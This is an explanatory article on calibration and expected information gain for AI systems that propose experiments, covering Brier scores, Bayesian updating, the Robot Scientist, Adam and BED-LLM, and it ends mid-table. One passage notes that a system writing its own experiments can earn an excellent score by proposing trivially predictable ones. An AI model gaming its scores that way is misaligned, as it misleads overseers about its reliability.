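# Calibrated uncertainty in AI systems that propose scientific experiments

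## What calibration means for an answer and for a proposed experiment

A forecaster that gives probabilities is calibrated when the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, the things it calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and so on. Weather forecasters were among the first to measure calibration. Machine-learning researchers now apply the same measures to language models, the systems behind chatbots.

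Most of that work concerns answers to questions, but some AI systems propose experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces their history back to Adam, a robot that chose and ran growth experiments on yeast to find out what particular genes do. Later systems choose drug compounds or reaction conditions, and language models can now write whole laboratory procedures. Whoever pays for the experiments will want to know how confident such a system is, but it is less obvious what that confidence should be about.

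### Scoring a probability forecast

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts. A single forecast of 0.8 cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated, because the event either happens or does not. Calibration also depends on which forecasts are in the collection, so a system that is calibrated on trivia questions may not be calibrated on laboratory results. The definition in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) makes this dependence explicit.

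Discrimination, a separate property from calibration, is the ability to give true statements higher probabilities than false ones, even if those probabilities are too high or too low. Suppose a system considers ten strains of yeast, each with a different gene deleted, and states the probability that each strain will grow only with the amino acid lysine added to its medium. It gives 0.9 to five strains and 0.6 to the other five. When the laboratory tests all ten, three of the strains given 0.9 need lysine, and none of the strains given 0.6 do.

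The system ranked the strains well. Of the 21 possible pairs of a strain that needs lysine and one that does not, it gave the higher probability to the one that needs it in 15 and the same probability to both in the other six. But its probabilities were poorly calibrated, since only 60% of the strains it gave a probability of 0.9 needed lysine, and none of those it gave 0.6 did.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed what is still the most common way to measure this, after meteorologists had argued for half a century about how to grade forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The three successes at 0.9 add 0.01 each, the two failures at 0.9 add 0.81 each, and the five failures at 0.6 add 0.36 each. The total is 3.45, which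 divided by ten forecasts gives a score of 0.345. Somebody who knew nothing about yeast and said 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25.

*Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) splits the score into a calibration part and a refinement part. To compute both, one first groups the forecasts by their stated probability. The calibration part is the squared gap between that probability and the group's observed frequency, averaged over all forecasts. The refinement part is the observed frequency times one minus that frequency, averaged the same way. It shrinks as the groups come closer to all-true or all-false, so it reflects discrimination. Here are the system's forecasts beside two alternatives.

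| Forecasts for the ten strains | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 for all ten | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 0.6 for the first five, 0 for the rest | 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

The forecaster who says 0.3 every time is perfectly calibrated, because three in ten strains did need lysine, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which strain to look at. The last row keeps the system's own grouping and changes only the labels. *Calibeating* (2022) defines refinement as the lowest Brier score that any relabelling of the forecasts could reach, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) extends the split to every proper scoring rule. Miscalibration is therefore easier to repair than a bad ranking, because it requires only new numbers and not new knowledge. The repair in the table used the outcomes, but in practice a laboratory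 has to learn the correction from earlier tests and rely on later tests being similar.

Checking calibration also requires enough tests. If 0.9 had been the right probability for the first five strains, there would still have been about an 8% chance of three or fewer successes. If 0.6 had been right for the other five, the chance of five failures would have been only about 1%. The ten results are therefore fairly good evidence that the system's 0.6 is too high, but rather weak evidence about its 0.9. Experiments cost far more than quiz questions, so having too few results is a persistent problem.

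A proper scoring rule is a score for probability forecasts that a forecaster optimises, in expectation, by reporting its actual belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper when the honest report is the only best one. The Brier score qualifies, and the proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected penalty is

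p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for saying 0.9. Leaving out the squaring would spoil this. With the plain difference as the penalty, the same forecaster expects 0.42 for an honest 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so exaggeration pays.

### Belief before and after a result

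An experiment is supposed to change what somebody believes, and probability theory has a rule for how. Suppose an eleventh yeast strain lacks a gene of unknown function, here called gene X, and the question is whether yeast needs gene X to make lysine. The design of an experiment is its full specification: what is done, to what, under which conditions, and what is measured. Here, the design is to grow the strain for 24 hours at 30 °C in two flasks, one with lysine and one without, and to measure how cloudy each becomes, because cloudiness shows growth.

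The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before the test, say 0.3. The likelihood is the probability of a result if a given hypothesis is true. Suppose that growth only in the flask with lysine has probability 0.9 if yeast needs gene X to make lysine, and 0.1 if it does not, since contamination and stray readings can hide or mimic the effect. Likelihoods like these make up the system's outcome model, which gives the probability of each possible result of a design under each hypothesis.

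The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the result. The probability that gene X is necessary and growth occurs only with lysine is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability of the same result with gene X not necessary is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If growth occurs only with lysine, the posterior is therefore 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. Any other result would lower the probability from 0.3 to about 0.05.

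The total, 0.34, is also the system's forecast probability that growth will depend on lysine. It combines epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about gene X that the test can reduce, with aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise from flasks and instruments that would remain even if the gene's function were known. The forecast alone does not show how much of each it contains. A badly chosen test might give some reading with probability 0.34 whether or not gene X matters. A forecast of 0.34 for that reading could be just as well calibrated, but the result would teach us nothing about the gene. King therefore recommends experiments whose possible outcomes have very different probabilities under the competing hypotheses.

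Whether uncertainty counts as reducible or irreducible depends on the equipment available. A coin toss is normally treated as irreducible chance, but Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, point out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty is whatever uncertainty experiments can reduce with the available equipment. In the yeast example, differences in the starting number of cells in each flask are noise if the laboratory measures only the final cloudiness, but it can remove part of that noise by counting the cells at the start.

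### Why a design has no answer key

Even for plain answers, a language model's probabilities need some processing before anyone can score them, because the model assigns them to strings of words, and many strings mean the same thing. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a clinical example. Given one prompt, a model assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation"; given a rewording with the same information, it assigns 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the probability of the shared meaning stays at 0.60. Dixon observes that theories of calibration start from a declared outcome, which a language model's output does not supply.

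For factual questions, Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers to the same question, group those that mean the same, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They then check whether that group matches the true answer. By this measure, models trained only to predict text were well calibrated on question-answering tasks. Models lost this calibration when they were instruction-trained with reinforcement learning or when they reasoned step by step before answering. This is discouraging for experiment planning, where a user would normally want an instruction-trained model that reasons at length.

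Sampling and grouping would work for experimental designs too. One could ask a model fifty times for a test of gene X and find that 45 of the replies propose essentially the two-flask experiment. That 90% share measures agreement among samples, and *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) warns that a model's samples can all agree and all be wrong. For a question about a capital city, a reference answer exposes the error. The two-flask experiment can't be checked this way because it is neither true nor false. It can be careless, uninformative or dangerous, but these are separate faults, and "90% confident in this experiment" has no meaning until someone specifies which event has a 90% chance of happening.

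A model's forecast of whether experts would have picked the same design can be scored, because that is a definite event. But the event concerns the habits of experts, and four other events are more relevant to what researchers want to know.

### Four events to forecast

The simplest of these events is that the procedure runs as written. The instructions must be exact enough for someone to tell whether a run followed them. King quotes a published yeast protocol that calls for incubation "with shaking overnight", and asks whether that means 20 revolutions per minute or 400, and 12 hours or 24. Even if the two-flask design specifies the volumes, shaking speed and hours, a robot told to dispense 100 microlitres may deliver some other amount because of a blockage or a drifting calibration. Whether a step ran as written can be known within the day if a sensor or a person checks it, but will probably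 never be known otherwise. A run may also follow the procedure exactly and still be worthless, for instance if the cells were dead on arrival. The flask with lysine would reveal this, because a living culture should grow there whatever gene X does.

A forecaster can also predict a specific result, for example that after 24 hours the flask without lysine will read below 0.1 on the cloudiness scale and the flask with lysine will read above 0.5. This event is the most like a quiz answer and the easiest to score, because the reading shows whether the forecast was right. But an inaccurate instrument can settle the forecast and still misreport the growth. The forecast is also conditional on the test taking place, so it cannot be scored if the laboratory picks another experiment.

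Another possible event is that the result changes belief about the question by a given amount, which needs a unit. In the gene X example, growth only with lysine moves the probability from 0.30 to 0.79, a shift of 49 percentage points, and any other result moves it by about 25. Information theorists would instead measure the change in entropy. Entropy is 1 bit when two hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call the drop in entropy after a particular result its information gain. The average over the possible results is the expected information gain, the usual measure of an experiment's worth. Growth only with lysine gains about 0.15 bits, because 0.79 still leaves the question fairly open, and any other result gains about 0.61. So growth only with lysine makes "belief will move by at least 40 points" true and "the test will gain at least half a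 bit" false, while any other result does the reverse.

The system can check either claim as soon as it has the reading, but the check relies on the system's own prior and likelihoods. If the true chance of a misleading result is 0.4 and the outcome model uses 0.1, the system can still compute exactly how far each result will move its belief, but that movement will be too large. Testing whether the posterior of 0.79 deserved trust requires independent evidence that settles what gene X does, and the same kind of evidence for many similar genes. Getting that evidence may take years, and for some questions it never becomes available.

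Last, the experiment may cause harm. King notes that a false sentence is merely undesirable, while a wrong command to a physical laboratory can wreck equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people. For the yeast test, one might define harm as an injury, a damaged instrument, or contamination of other people's cultures within thirty days. A broken flask is obvious at once, but contamination may surface weeks later, and nobody may trace it back to the experiment. If the laboratory cancels the run because the forecast chance of harm was high, it will not find out whether the forecast was right. Rare harms are hard to score even when every run goes ahead. A hundred runs without harm are about 90% likely if the chance of harm per run is one in a thousand and 99% likely if it is one in ten thousand, so that result barely helps to tell the two apart.

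A high probability for one of these events implies little about the others. An experiment that grows unmodified yeast in a rich medium will almost certainly run as written, give the predicted result and hurt nobody, but it won't change any belief about gene X.

### Choosing a design and writing one

How hard it is to name the event depends on where the designs come from. King distinguishes between selecting experiments efficiently, which assumes a predefined list or family of settings, and inventing an experiment, where the system must produce a valid procedure from a hypothesis, the available materials and the laboratory's capabilities. Adam selected from growth tests much like the two-flask experiment, and people had already fixed what it could do and measure. King judges that every existing system still works within some limited class of experiments, and that those built on language models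 mostly recombine operations already described in their documentation or training data.

When experiments come from a fixed list, one definition of the result covers them all. Technicians have usually debugged the shared procedure, so there is little concern about whether it will run, and a hundred past growth tests provide some evidence about the calibration of the next forecast. An experiment generator, a model that writes or samples new designs, has fewer of these advantages. Each design has its own procedure, measurement and definition of success, and it is debatable whether a 0.9 forecast for a growth test and a 0.9 forecast for a newly invented microscope assay should be counted together when assessing calibration. Computer checks before the run can catch impossible schedules or missing reagents, but King acknowledges that they cannot establish that the experiment will work.

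Scoring is also easier to distort when the same system writes the design and the forecast. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts of an event that someone else has chosen, but a system that chooses its own experiments can earn an excellent Brier score by proposing ones like the unmodified yeast, whose results anyone could have predicted. A design written from scratch also has no natural set of alternatives, so somebody has to decide which unwritten ones count before anyone can check the claim that it would change beliefs the most. When a system picks from a list of twenty growth tests, that claim is definite, and a laboratory with enough money could check it by running all twenty.

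## Expected information gain as a measure of an experiment's worth

To claim that one growth test out of twenty would change beliefs the most, a system must score each test before anyone runs it. The usual score, expected information gain, goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), he applied entropy, which Claude Shannon had developed for the theory of communication, to experiments meant to produce knowledge rather than a decision.

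### Deriving the measure

Write θ for the unknown (here, whether yeast needs gene X to make lysine), ξ for the design and y for the result. The entropy of the prior, summed over the hypotheses, is

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ).

The same formula applied to the posterior gives H(θ | y). The expected information gain (EIG) is the average drop from the first to the second, with each result weighted by its forecast probability:

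EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | ξ) H(θ | y, ξ).

For the gene X test with its prior of 0.3, this comes to 0.34 × 0.148 + 0.66 × 0.615, or about 0.46 bits.

There is a second way to write this. Bayes' rule implies that p(θ | y)/p(θ) equals p(y | θ)/p(y), because both equal the joint probability of θ and y divided by the product of their separate probabilities. The EIG is the average logarithm of the left-hand ratio, so it is also the average logarithm of the right-hand one, which gives

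EIG(ξ) = H(y | ξ) − Σ p(θ) H(y | θ, ξ).

This quantity is the mutual information between the result and the hypothesis. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is also the amount by which learning the true θ would be expected to reduce uncertainty about the result. The first term is the total uncertainty in the forecast and the sum subtracted from it is the aleatoric part, so the EIG is the epistemic part.

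### A clean test, a noisy test and an overconfident system

Suppose the two hypotheses about gene X each have probability 0.5. A clean version of the two-flask test comes out positive with probability 0.9 if yeast needs the gene and 0.1 if it does not. The probability of a positive result is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the entropy of the result is 1 bit. Once we know which hypothesis is true, the entropy of the result is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits in either case. The EIG is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The first formula gives the same answer, because the probability that yeast needs the gene starts at 0.5, where the entropy is 1 bit, and the result moves it to 0.9 or 0.1, where the entropy is 0.469 bits.

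A noisy version, done with badly washed flasks, comes out positive with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The same calculation gives 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits. Its error rate is four times as high, but it yields about one eighteenth as much information. The forecast of a positive result is 50% for both versions, so a good calibration record would not help in choosing which one to run.

Now suppose the system wrongly assigns 95% probability to the hypothesis that yeast needs gene X, when the evidence supports only 50%. It then expects a positive result from the clean test with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The entropy of that forecast is 0.584 bits, and subtracting the 0.469 bits due to noise leaves an expected information gain of 0.115 bits.

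| Belief that yeast needs gene X | Chance of a positive result if it does / does not | Forecast of a positive result | EIG in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 / 0.1 | 50% | 0.531 |
| 50% | 0.6 / 0.4 | 50% | 0.029 |
| 95% | 0.9 / 0.1 | 86% | 0.115 |
| 95% | 0.6 / 0.4 | 59% | 0.006 |

Overconfidence thus makes a good experiment look hardly worth running. It does not change which of these two tests scores higher, because both address the same question, but it does harm when tests of different questions compete for lab time. A test of some other gene, about which the system is rightly undecided, would score 0.119 bits even with an error rate of 30%, so the overconfident system would run that test first.

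We can also calculate how much the system would actually learn from the clean test. Suppose only half of the hypotheses to which it gives 95% probability are true. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper scoring rule, penalizes a forecaster by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the truth. The system's average penalty is 2.20 bits before the test and 1.14 bits after it, an improvement of 1.06 bits, which is about nine times what the system predicted.

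Most of that improvement comes from negative results, which the system gives a 14% chance but which would actually occur half the time. A negative result lowers its belief from 95% to 68%. This raises the entropy from 0.29 bits to 0.91, so the result is a loss of 0.62 bits by Lindley's subtraction, even though it starts to correct the mistake. By the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, the same result is a gain of 0.53 bits. The two measures have the same average over results, so they lead to the same choice of experiment, but the difference matters to anyone who grades experiments afterwards by the information they brought.

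Too much confidence in the outcome model, by contrast, makes the system overestimate a test's worth. If the flasks are dirty and the system believes they are clean, it values the test at 0.531 bits when it is worth 0.029 bits. A procedure that can fail unnoticed leads to the same kind of overestimate.

### Coin tosses, side issues and experiments that pay later

An experiment can have an unpredictable result and still provide no information about the hypotheses. A coin toss, for example, has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as the clean test at 50%, so a rule that chose the experiment with the least predictable result would rank them equally. But the coin comes up heads half the time whichever hypothesis about gene X is true, so both terms of the second formula equal 1 bit and the EIG is zero.

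A harder case is an experiment that gives real information about the wrong question. Suppose the system is also unsure whether its yeast stock is fast-growing or slow-growing, at 50% each. Growing the stock in a rich medium settles that question and gains a full bit, while the clean test gains only 0.531 bits. A system that scores information about everything in its model will therefore choose to measure growth speed. Rainforth and colleagues call quantities like this nuisance parameters, meaning that the model needs them but nobody wants to learn about them for their own sake. The system should therefore define θ as the gene's function alone when scoring designs. It should still update its beliefs about growth speed when data come in, because the speed affects how it should interpret later flasks.

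Researchers sometimes measure information about the wrong quantity. In active learning, where a model picks which data people should label for it, the standard score measures information about the model's parameters, but users mostly care about its predictions. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, measure a sample's information about a parameter separately from its information about a prediction. Someone has to choose between these measures before the calculation starts.

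EIG can also miss an experiment that is useful only in combination with a later one. Suppose a dye turns cells red or blue depending on whether they make lysine, but the label showing which colour means which has been lost. Staining the strain without gene X produces a colour that nobody can interpret, so by itself it gives no information about the gene. Staining ordinary yeast, which certainly makes lysine, shows what the colours mean but also gives no information about the gene. Together the two stainings settle the question and gain 1 bit. A system that chooses the experiment with the highest EIG at each step would skip both and run the noisy test, whose EIG is 0.029 bits.

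Rainforth and colleagues describe this step-by-step choice as the traditional approach to adaptive experiments, and as slightly suboptimal for this reason. The better target is the total EIG of a whole sequence, which equals the sum of the expected gains at each step, here 0 + 1. This total is hard to optimize because the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length.

### When the result has to inform a decision

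Lindley set decisions aside, but many laboratories run experiments to inform them. The value of information is the expected payoff of the best action after seeing the result, minus the expected payoff of the best action available now. Suppose a company can invest in a product that will earn £100,000 if yeast needs gene X and lose £100,000 if it doesn't. If the probability that yeast needs the gene is 50%, investing has an expected profit of zero. A positive result from the clean test raises the probability to 90% and the expected profit to £80,000. After a negative result, the company doesn't invest and its profit is zero. The two results are equally likely, so the test is worth £40,000. By the same reasoning, the noisy test is worth £10,000, a quarter as much, although it provides only about an eighteenth of the information.

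If the possible loss rises to £1.9 million, the company should invest only if its belief exceeds 95%. One positive result raises that belief to just 90%, so the clean test alone has no value for the decision, though its EIG is still 0.531 bits. Two clean tests with independent errors can raise the belief to 98.8%, and the pair is worth £31,000. This is the same effect as in the lost dye label example, measured in money.

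Miscalibration distorts the calculated value of the test more than it distorted the EIG. At the original stakes, a company that trusted the system's mistaken 95% would invest whatever the result, because even a negative one would leave its belief at 68%. It would therefore calculate the value of the test as zero, whereas the correct belief makes it £40,000.

The value of information equals the EIG in the special case where the only "action" is to state a probability and the payoff is the logarithmic score. With the Brier score as the payoff, the clean test is worth 0.16 and the noisy one 0.01, a slightly different ratio from the one the EIG gives. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, notes that statisticians do not universally agree on which quantities qualify as measures of information, and proposes minimum requirements for any such measure.

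The right measure depends on the laboratory's goal. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) separates experiments chosen to gain information from those chosen to reach an objective, such as finding the most efficient catalyst. A chemist looking for the best catalyst has little use for precise knowledge of the bad ones. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (Reyes and Powell, 2020) recommends a form of value of information called the knowledge gradient, which is the expected value of running one more noisy experiment. It is intended for problems such as drug discovery, where a laboratory may have 100,000 candidate molecules and money to test 40 or 50.

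### Why the calculation is expensive

With two hypotheses and two possible results, the EIG involves four likelihoods and can be calculated by hand. If the result is a growth curve with hundreds of readings and the unknown is a set of twenty reaction rates, there are too many possible results to list, so a program has to simulate some. It draws a set of rates from the prior, simulates a curve, and compares the probability of that curve under those rates with its overall probability. The overall probability is an average over all the rates that might be true, so the program has to compute a separate average for each simulated curve.

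This is nested Monte Carlo estimation. With 10,000 simulated curves and 100 inner draws for each, a single design takes a million likelihood calculations, and the program must repeat them for every design it considers. Cutting the typical error tenfold takes about a hundred times the computing for an ordinary simulated average, but about a thousand times for the nested version, based on the convergence rates that Rainforth and colleagues give. The nested version also overstates the EIG on average if there are few inner draws, although newer estimators can remove this bias.

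Variational estimators replace the inner average with an approximation that is learned once and reused for every simulated result. A program might train a simple model q(y) on simulated curves and use it in place of the overall probability p(y). The computation needed to learn q is then added to the computation needed for averaging, not multiplied by it. An imperfect q always raises the estimate. In the clean test at 50%, for example, a q that assigned positive results a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5 would give 0.657 bits rather than the true 0.531. One can also approximate the posterior, in which case errors lower the estimate. A learned posterior of 80% where the correct one is 90% gives 0.478 bits. Computing both kinds of estimate gives an upper and a lower bound on the true value.

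The approximate posterior usually comes from an amortised network, a neural network that takes any result as input and returns a posterior, so the program needs to train it only once rather than for each result. Deep adaptive design, which Rainforth and colleagues helped to develop, amortises the choice of experiment as well. Before the real experiments start, a network is trained on simulated ones and learns to choose the next design directly from the previous designs and results. Its training target is the total EIG of the sequence, so it can learn to take a step like reading the dye on ordinary yeast first. The review reports that this method produces better designs than the greedy approach and chooses them almost instantly. Discrete choices, such as which reagent to use, are still difficult for it because the training works by small adjustments.

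All of this makes the calculation faster but doesn't make its inputs more accurate. If the prior is 95% when it should be 50%, even a perfect estimator will return 0.115 bits for the clean test. No estimator can account for an explanation that is missing from the hypotheses.

### Prices and the Robot Scientist

EIG also leaves out what experiments cost. Dividing bits by price accounts for cost, but can favour the worse test when time is also limited. If the clean test costs £400 and the noisy one £10, the noisy test gives about twice as many bits per pound. But a laboratory with time for only five tests would get less than 0.15 bits from five noisy ones, while a single clean test would give it 0.531.

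The Robot Scientist, an early laboratory robot and a predecessor of Adam, used a better rule. King, Whelan and colleagues (2004) describe it in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*. Its task was to work out which yeast genes code for which enzymes in the pathway that makes the aromatic amino acids. Biologists already knew the answers, so the team could score the robot's answers. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot had strains lacking one of eight genes and could add one or two of nine chemicals to the growth medium, which gave 45 media for each strain and 360 possible experiments. If a chemical restores a strain's growth, the missing enzyme normally acts before that chemical in the pathway.

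The selection rule came from Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, in *Combining Inductive Logic Programming, Active Learning and Robotics*. Each hypothesis gets a probability that depends on how compactly it accounts for the data so far. Each test t has a price C(t) and divides the set of hypotheses H into those that predict growth, H₁, and those that predict none, H₀. The probability of growth, p(t), is the summed probability of the hypotheses in H₁. If T is the set of available tests, the ideal plan has the lowest expected cost (EC) of eliminating all hypotheses but one:

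EC(H, T) = min over t of [C(t) + p(t) EC(H₁, T − t) + (1 − p(t)) EC(H₀, T − t)].

This looks ahead to the end of the investigation, so it avoids the greedy mistake. But the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The robot therefore approximated each future cost as the average price of the remaining tests times the entropy of the remaining hypotheses, which estimates how many yes-or-no tests are still to come. It rounded the logarithms in the entropy up to whole numbers. If all prices were equal and there were no rounding, the rule would pick the test with the highest EIG.

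Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely. One test costs 10 and separates one hypothesis from the other three, and another costs 50 and splits them two and two. If later tests cost 100 on average, the total under the rule is 160 for the cheap test and 150 for the expensive one, so the rule selects the expensive one. If later tests cost 60 on average, the totals are 100 and 110, so the rule selects the cheap one.

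King and colleagues compared the rule with two others: always running the cheapest experiment not yet done, and choosing at random. They report that their rule cut costs threefold against cheapest-first and a hundredfold against random choice. The hundredfold figure is less impressive than it sounds because one chemical dominates the cost of random experiments. On the project's price list, eight of the nine chemicals have relative costs between 10 and 633, while the ninth, phosphoenolpyruvate, costs 9,375 and appears in one in five of the possible media. If the price of a pair of chemicals is the sum of their individual prices, phosphoenolpyruvate accounts for 89% of the expected cost of a random experiment, so a rule could beat random choice by a wide margin just by avoiding it. The threefold saving is more meaningful because cheapest-first is a stronger baseline. In earlier simulations,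 Bryant and colleagues had reported that they saved money compared with random choice, but they claimed to save only time compared with cheapest-first.

The team also compared the robot with nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. Craven (2009), in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, quotes their finding that the robot did not differ significantly from the best of the nine in the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy. With nine people, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

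The rule handles noise poorly because it assumes that each hypothesis predicts growth or no growth with certainty. *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) puts the noise in the robot's growth readings at about 25%, mostly from contamination. A test that divides two equally likely hypotheses is expected to yield 1 bit of information if it never errs, but only 0.19 bits if it relies on a single reading that is wrong a quarter of the time. The robot's controls would have recovered some of this loss, and the robot still beat the other two strategies under these conditions. Its success is evidence that the ranking of experiments was useful, but the published comparison does not test whether hypotheses given a 70% probability were true 70% of the time.

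Adam later worked in a similar way. *Representation of probabilistic scientific knowledge* describes a run in which Adam started with eight hypotheses, each with a probability of 1/8, and chose experiments by the hypotheses' probabilities, the price of the compounds and the predicted information gain. Adam stopped when one hypothesis had a probability of 1 and the others had 0. A probability of exactly 1 is overconfident when readings are noisy, and under Bayes' rule no later result can lower it, so every further experiment on the question has an EIG of zero.

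Researchers have since applied the approach to much larger models of metabolism. In *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions*, a system that selected its experiments recovered deleted gene functions at about 10% of the cost of random selection, averaged over ten repeats. The experiments were simulated, and the data came from the same metabolic model that the system was trying to restore. In a real laboratory, part of the saving would depend on how well the model predicted the behavior of living cells.

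## Generating experiments from a language model's own beliefs

People gave the Robot Scientist a model of the metabolic pathway and a fixed list of experiments. For most research questions, nobody has written down either, but a language model can substitute for both. Prompting it for possible explanations produces a sample of hypotheses that can serve as the prior. It can also write the candidate experiments and act as an outcome model, giving probabilities for the possible results when prompted with a hypothesis and an experiment.

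*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that takes all three parts from one model. Two teams have since trained models to do the same job without the calculation. The "experiments" in all of this work are questions put to a simulated respondent, usually another language model, not laboratory procedures.

### From even splits to information gain

An earlier method makes the problem simpler. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, wanted models to ask clarifying questions about vague requests, for example for a computer program. Their method samples solutions that fit the request, treats them as equally likely, and assumes that each solution settles the answer to any question. If n(a) of the N solutions imply answer a, the uncertainty left after the question is on average

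(1/N) Σ n(a) log₂ n(a).

The most even split always leaves the least uncertainty. With 16 solutions, a question that divides them eight and eight leaves 3 bits, compared with 3.19 for a division of twelve and four.

This fails when even someone who knows the solution would be uncertain of the answer. Suppose the task is to identify a famous person, and one possible question is whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal. Knowing that the person is Hugh Laurie would hardly help anyone predict the answer, so the question is nearly as useless as the coin toss in the gene X example.

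### One turn of BED-LLM

Choudhury and colleagues tested their system mainly on Twenty Questions, a game in which the questioner must identify a hidden target with at most 20 yes-or-no questions. Earlier answers might, for example, have established that the target is a man born in the twentieth century.

The system starts by prompting the model for a varied list of names as hypotheses. It requests them all at once because independent requests produce too little variety. In one game, 200 separate samples fell mostly on a handful of people, notably Vincent van Gogh. The system then checks each name against every earlier answer and drops the name if the model gives any of those answers a probability below 0.2 for that person. In one game, this filter removed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks, whom GPT-4o-mini had listed after learning that the target was male. Names from the previous turn stay on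 the list if they fit the latest answer. The system repeats the sampling up to three times to reach about 15 names, and gives them all equal probability.

Next, the model writes 15 candidate questions. It sees the names and a request for questions that divide them roughly evenly. The system scores each question x by reading off the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" under each hypothesis θₙ:

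EIG(x) ≈ H[(1/N) Σ p(y | θₙ, x)] − (1/N) Σ H[p(y | θₙ, x)].

This is the second EIG formula from the previous discussion, with the sampled names in place of the full prior. There are only two possible answers, so the program can sum over them exactly without nested simulation. In the paper's illustration, the answer to whether the person is European has a total uncertainty of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the person were known, so the question scores 0.80. The question about metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01. The system asks the question with the highest score, adds the answer to the history and starts again.

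The filter is only a rough substitute for Bayes' rule. A hypothesis that gave the observed answer a probability of 0.25 keeps the same weight as one that gave it 0.99. After three such answers, Bayes' rule would increase the second hypothesis's weight relative to the first by a factor of about 62. Hard rejection would also be risky in a laboratory. The clean gene X test misleads one time in ten, so the true hypothesis gives a misleading result a probability of 0.1, which is below the threshold. A single misleading reading would therefore eliminate the true hypothesis, and later readings could not restore it, because the filter checks every new sample against the whole history. The chance of this happening over five clean tests is 41%.

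### Why the order of construction matters

A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of hypothesis and result. In probability theory, starting from the hypothesis or from the result gives the same joint distribution. With a language model, the two orders generally give different distributions, because each answer comes from a separate prompt and nothing ensures that the answers are consistent.

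Suppose a model supplies the original prior and likelihoods for the gene X test, which gave an EIG of 0.46 bits. Now suppose we prompt the same model in the other order, asking first how likely each result is and then how likely it is that the gene is needed given each result. The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to growth only with lysine. It puts the probability that the gene is needed at 0.8 after that result and 0.3 after any other. Each number looks reasonable, but together they imply a prior of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, twice the 0.3 that the model gave when asked directly. The EIG is now 0.19 bits. The implied prior can also change from one candidate experiment to the next, even though considering an experiment should not change the model's belief about the gene.

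Choudhury and colleagues choose between the two formulas for the EIG based on which of the model's probabilities are most trustworthy. Each formula needs actual probabilities for its conditional part (results given a hypothesis, or hypotheses given a result), while samples are enough for the other part. In Twenty Questions, the answer is one word and the hypothesis could be anything, so they use the probabilities of answers given a hypothesis. They recommend using the probabilities of hypotheses given a result when the hypotheses are simple and the results complicated. This may be true of many laboratory experiments, such as those that test whether a gene matters and produce a microscope image.

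A related choice in BED-LLM may not work in the laboratory either. When BED-LLM predicts the next answer, it leaves earlier answers out of the prompt, assuming that the hypothesis contains everything relevant. Including them lowered the success rate in 13 of 15 comparisons. But Choudhury and colleagues say that earlier results have to be included when the hypothesis is only a yes or no. For instance, whether yeast needs gene X does not determine how fast the stock grows, and results from earlier flasks are evidence about that growth rate.

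### Results on Twenty Questions and film preferences

The main tests used six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, and 100 targets in each of three categories (animals, celebrities and things). The questioner never saw the list of targets. The table shows success rates averaged over the 18 combinations of model and category, calculated from the published figures.

| Method | How it chooses a question | Success rate |
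|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | The model writes a question | 30% |
| Reasoning first | The model reasons, then writes a question | 40% |
| Even split | Divides the filtered hypotheses most evenly | 55% |
| BED-LLM | Highest EIG on filtered hypotheses | 71% |
| BED-LLM, total uncertainty only | Least predictable answer | 58% |
| BED-LLM, reverse order | EIG built from answer to hypothesis | 42% |
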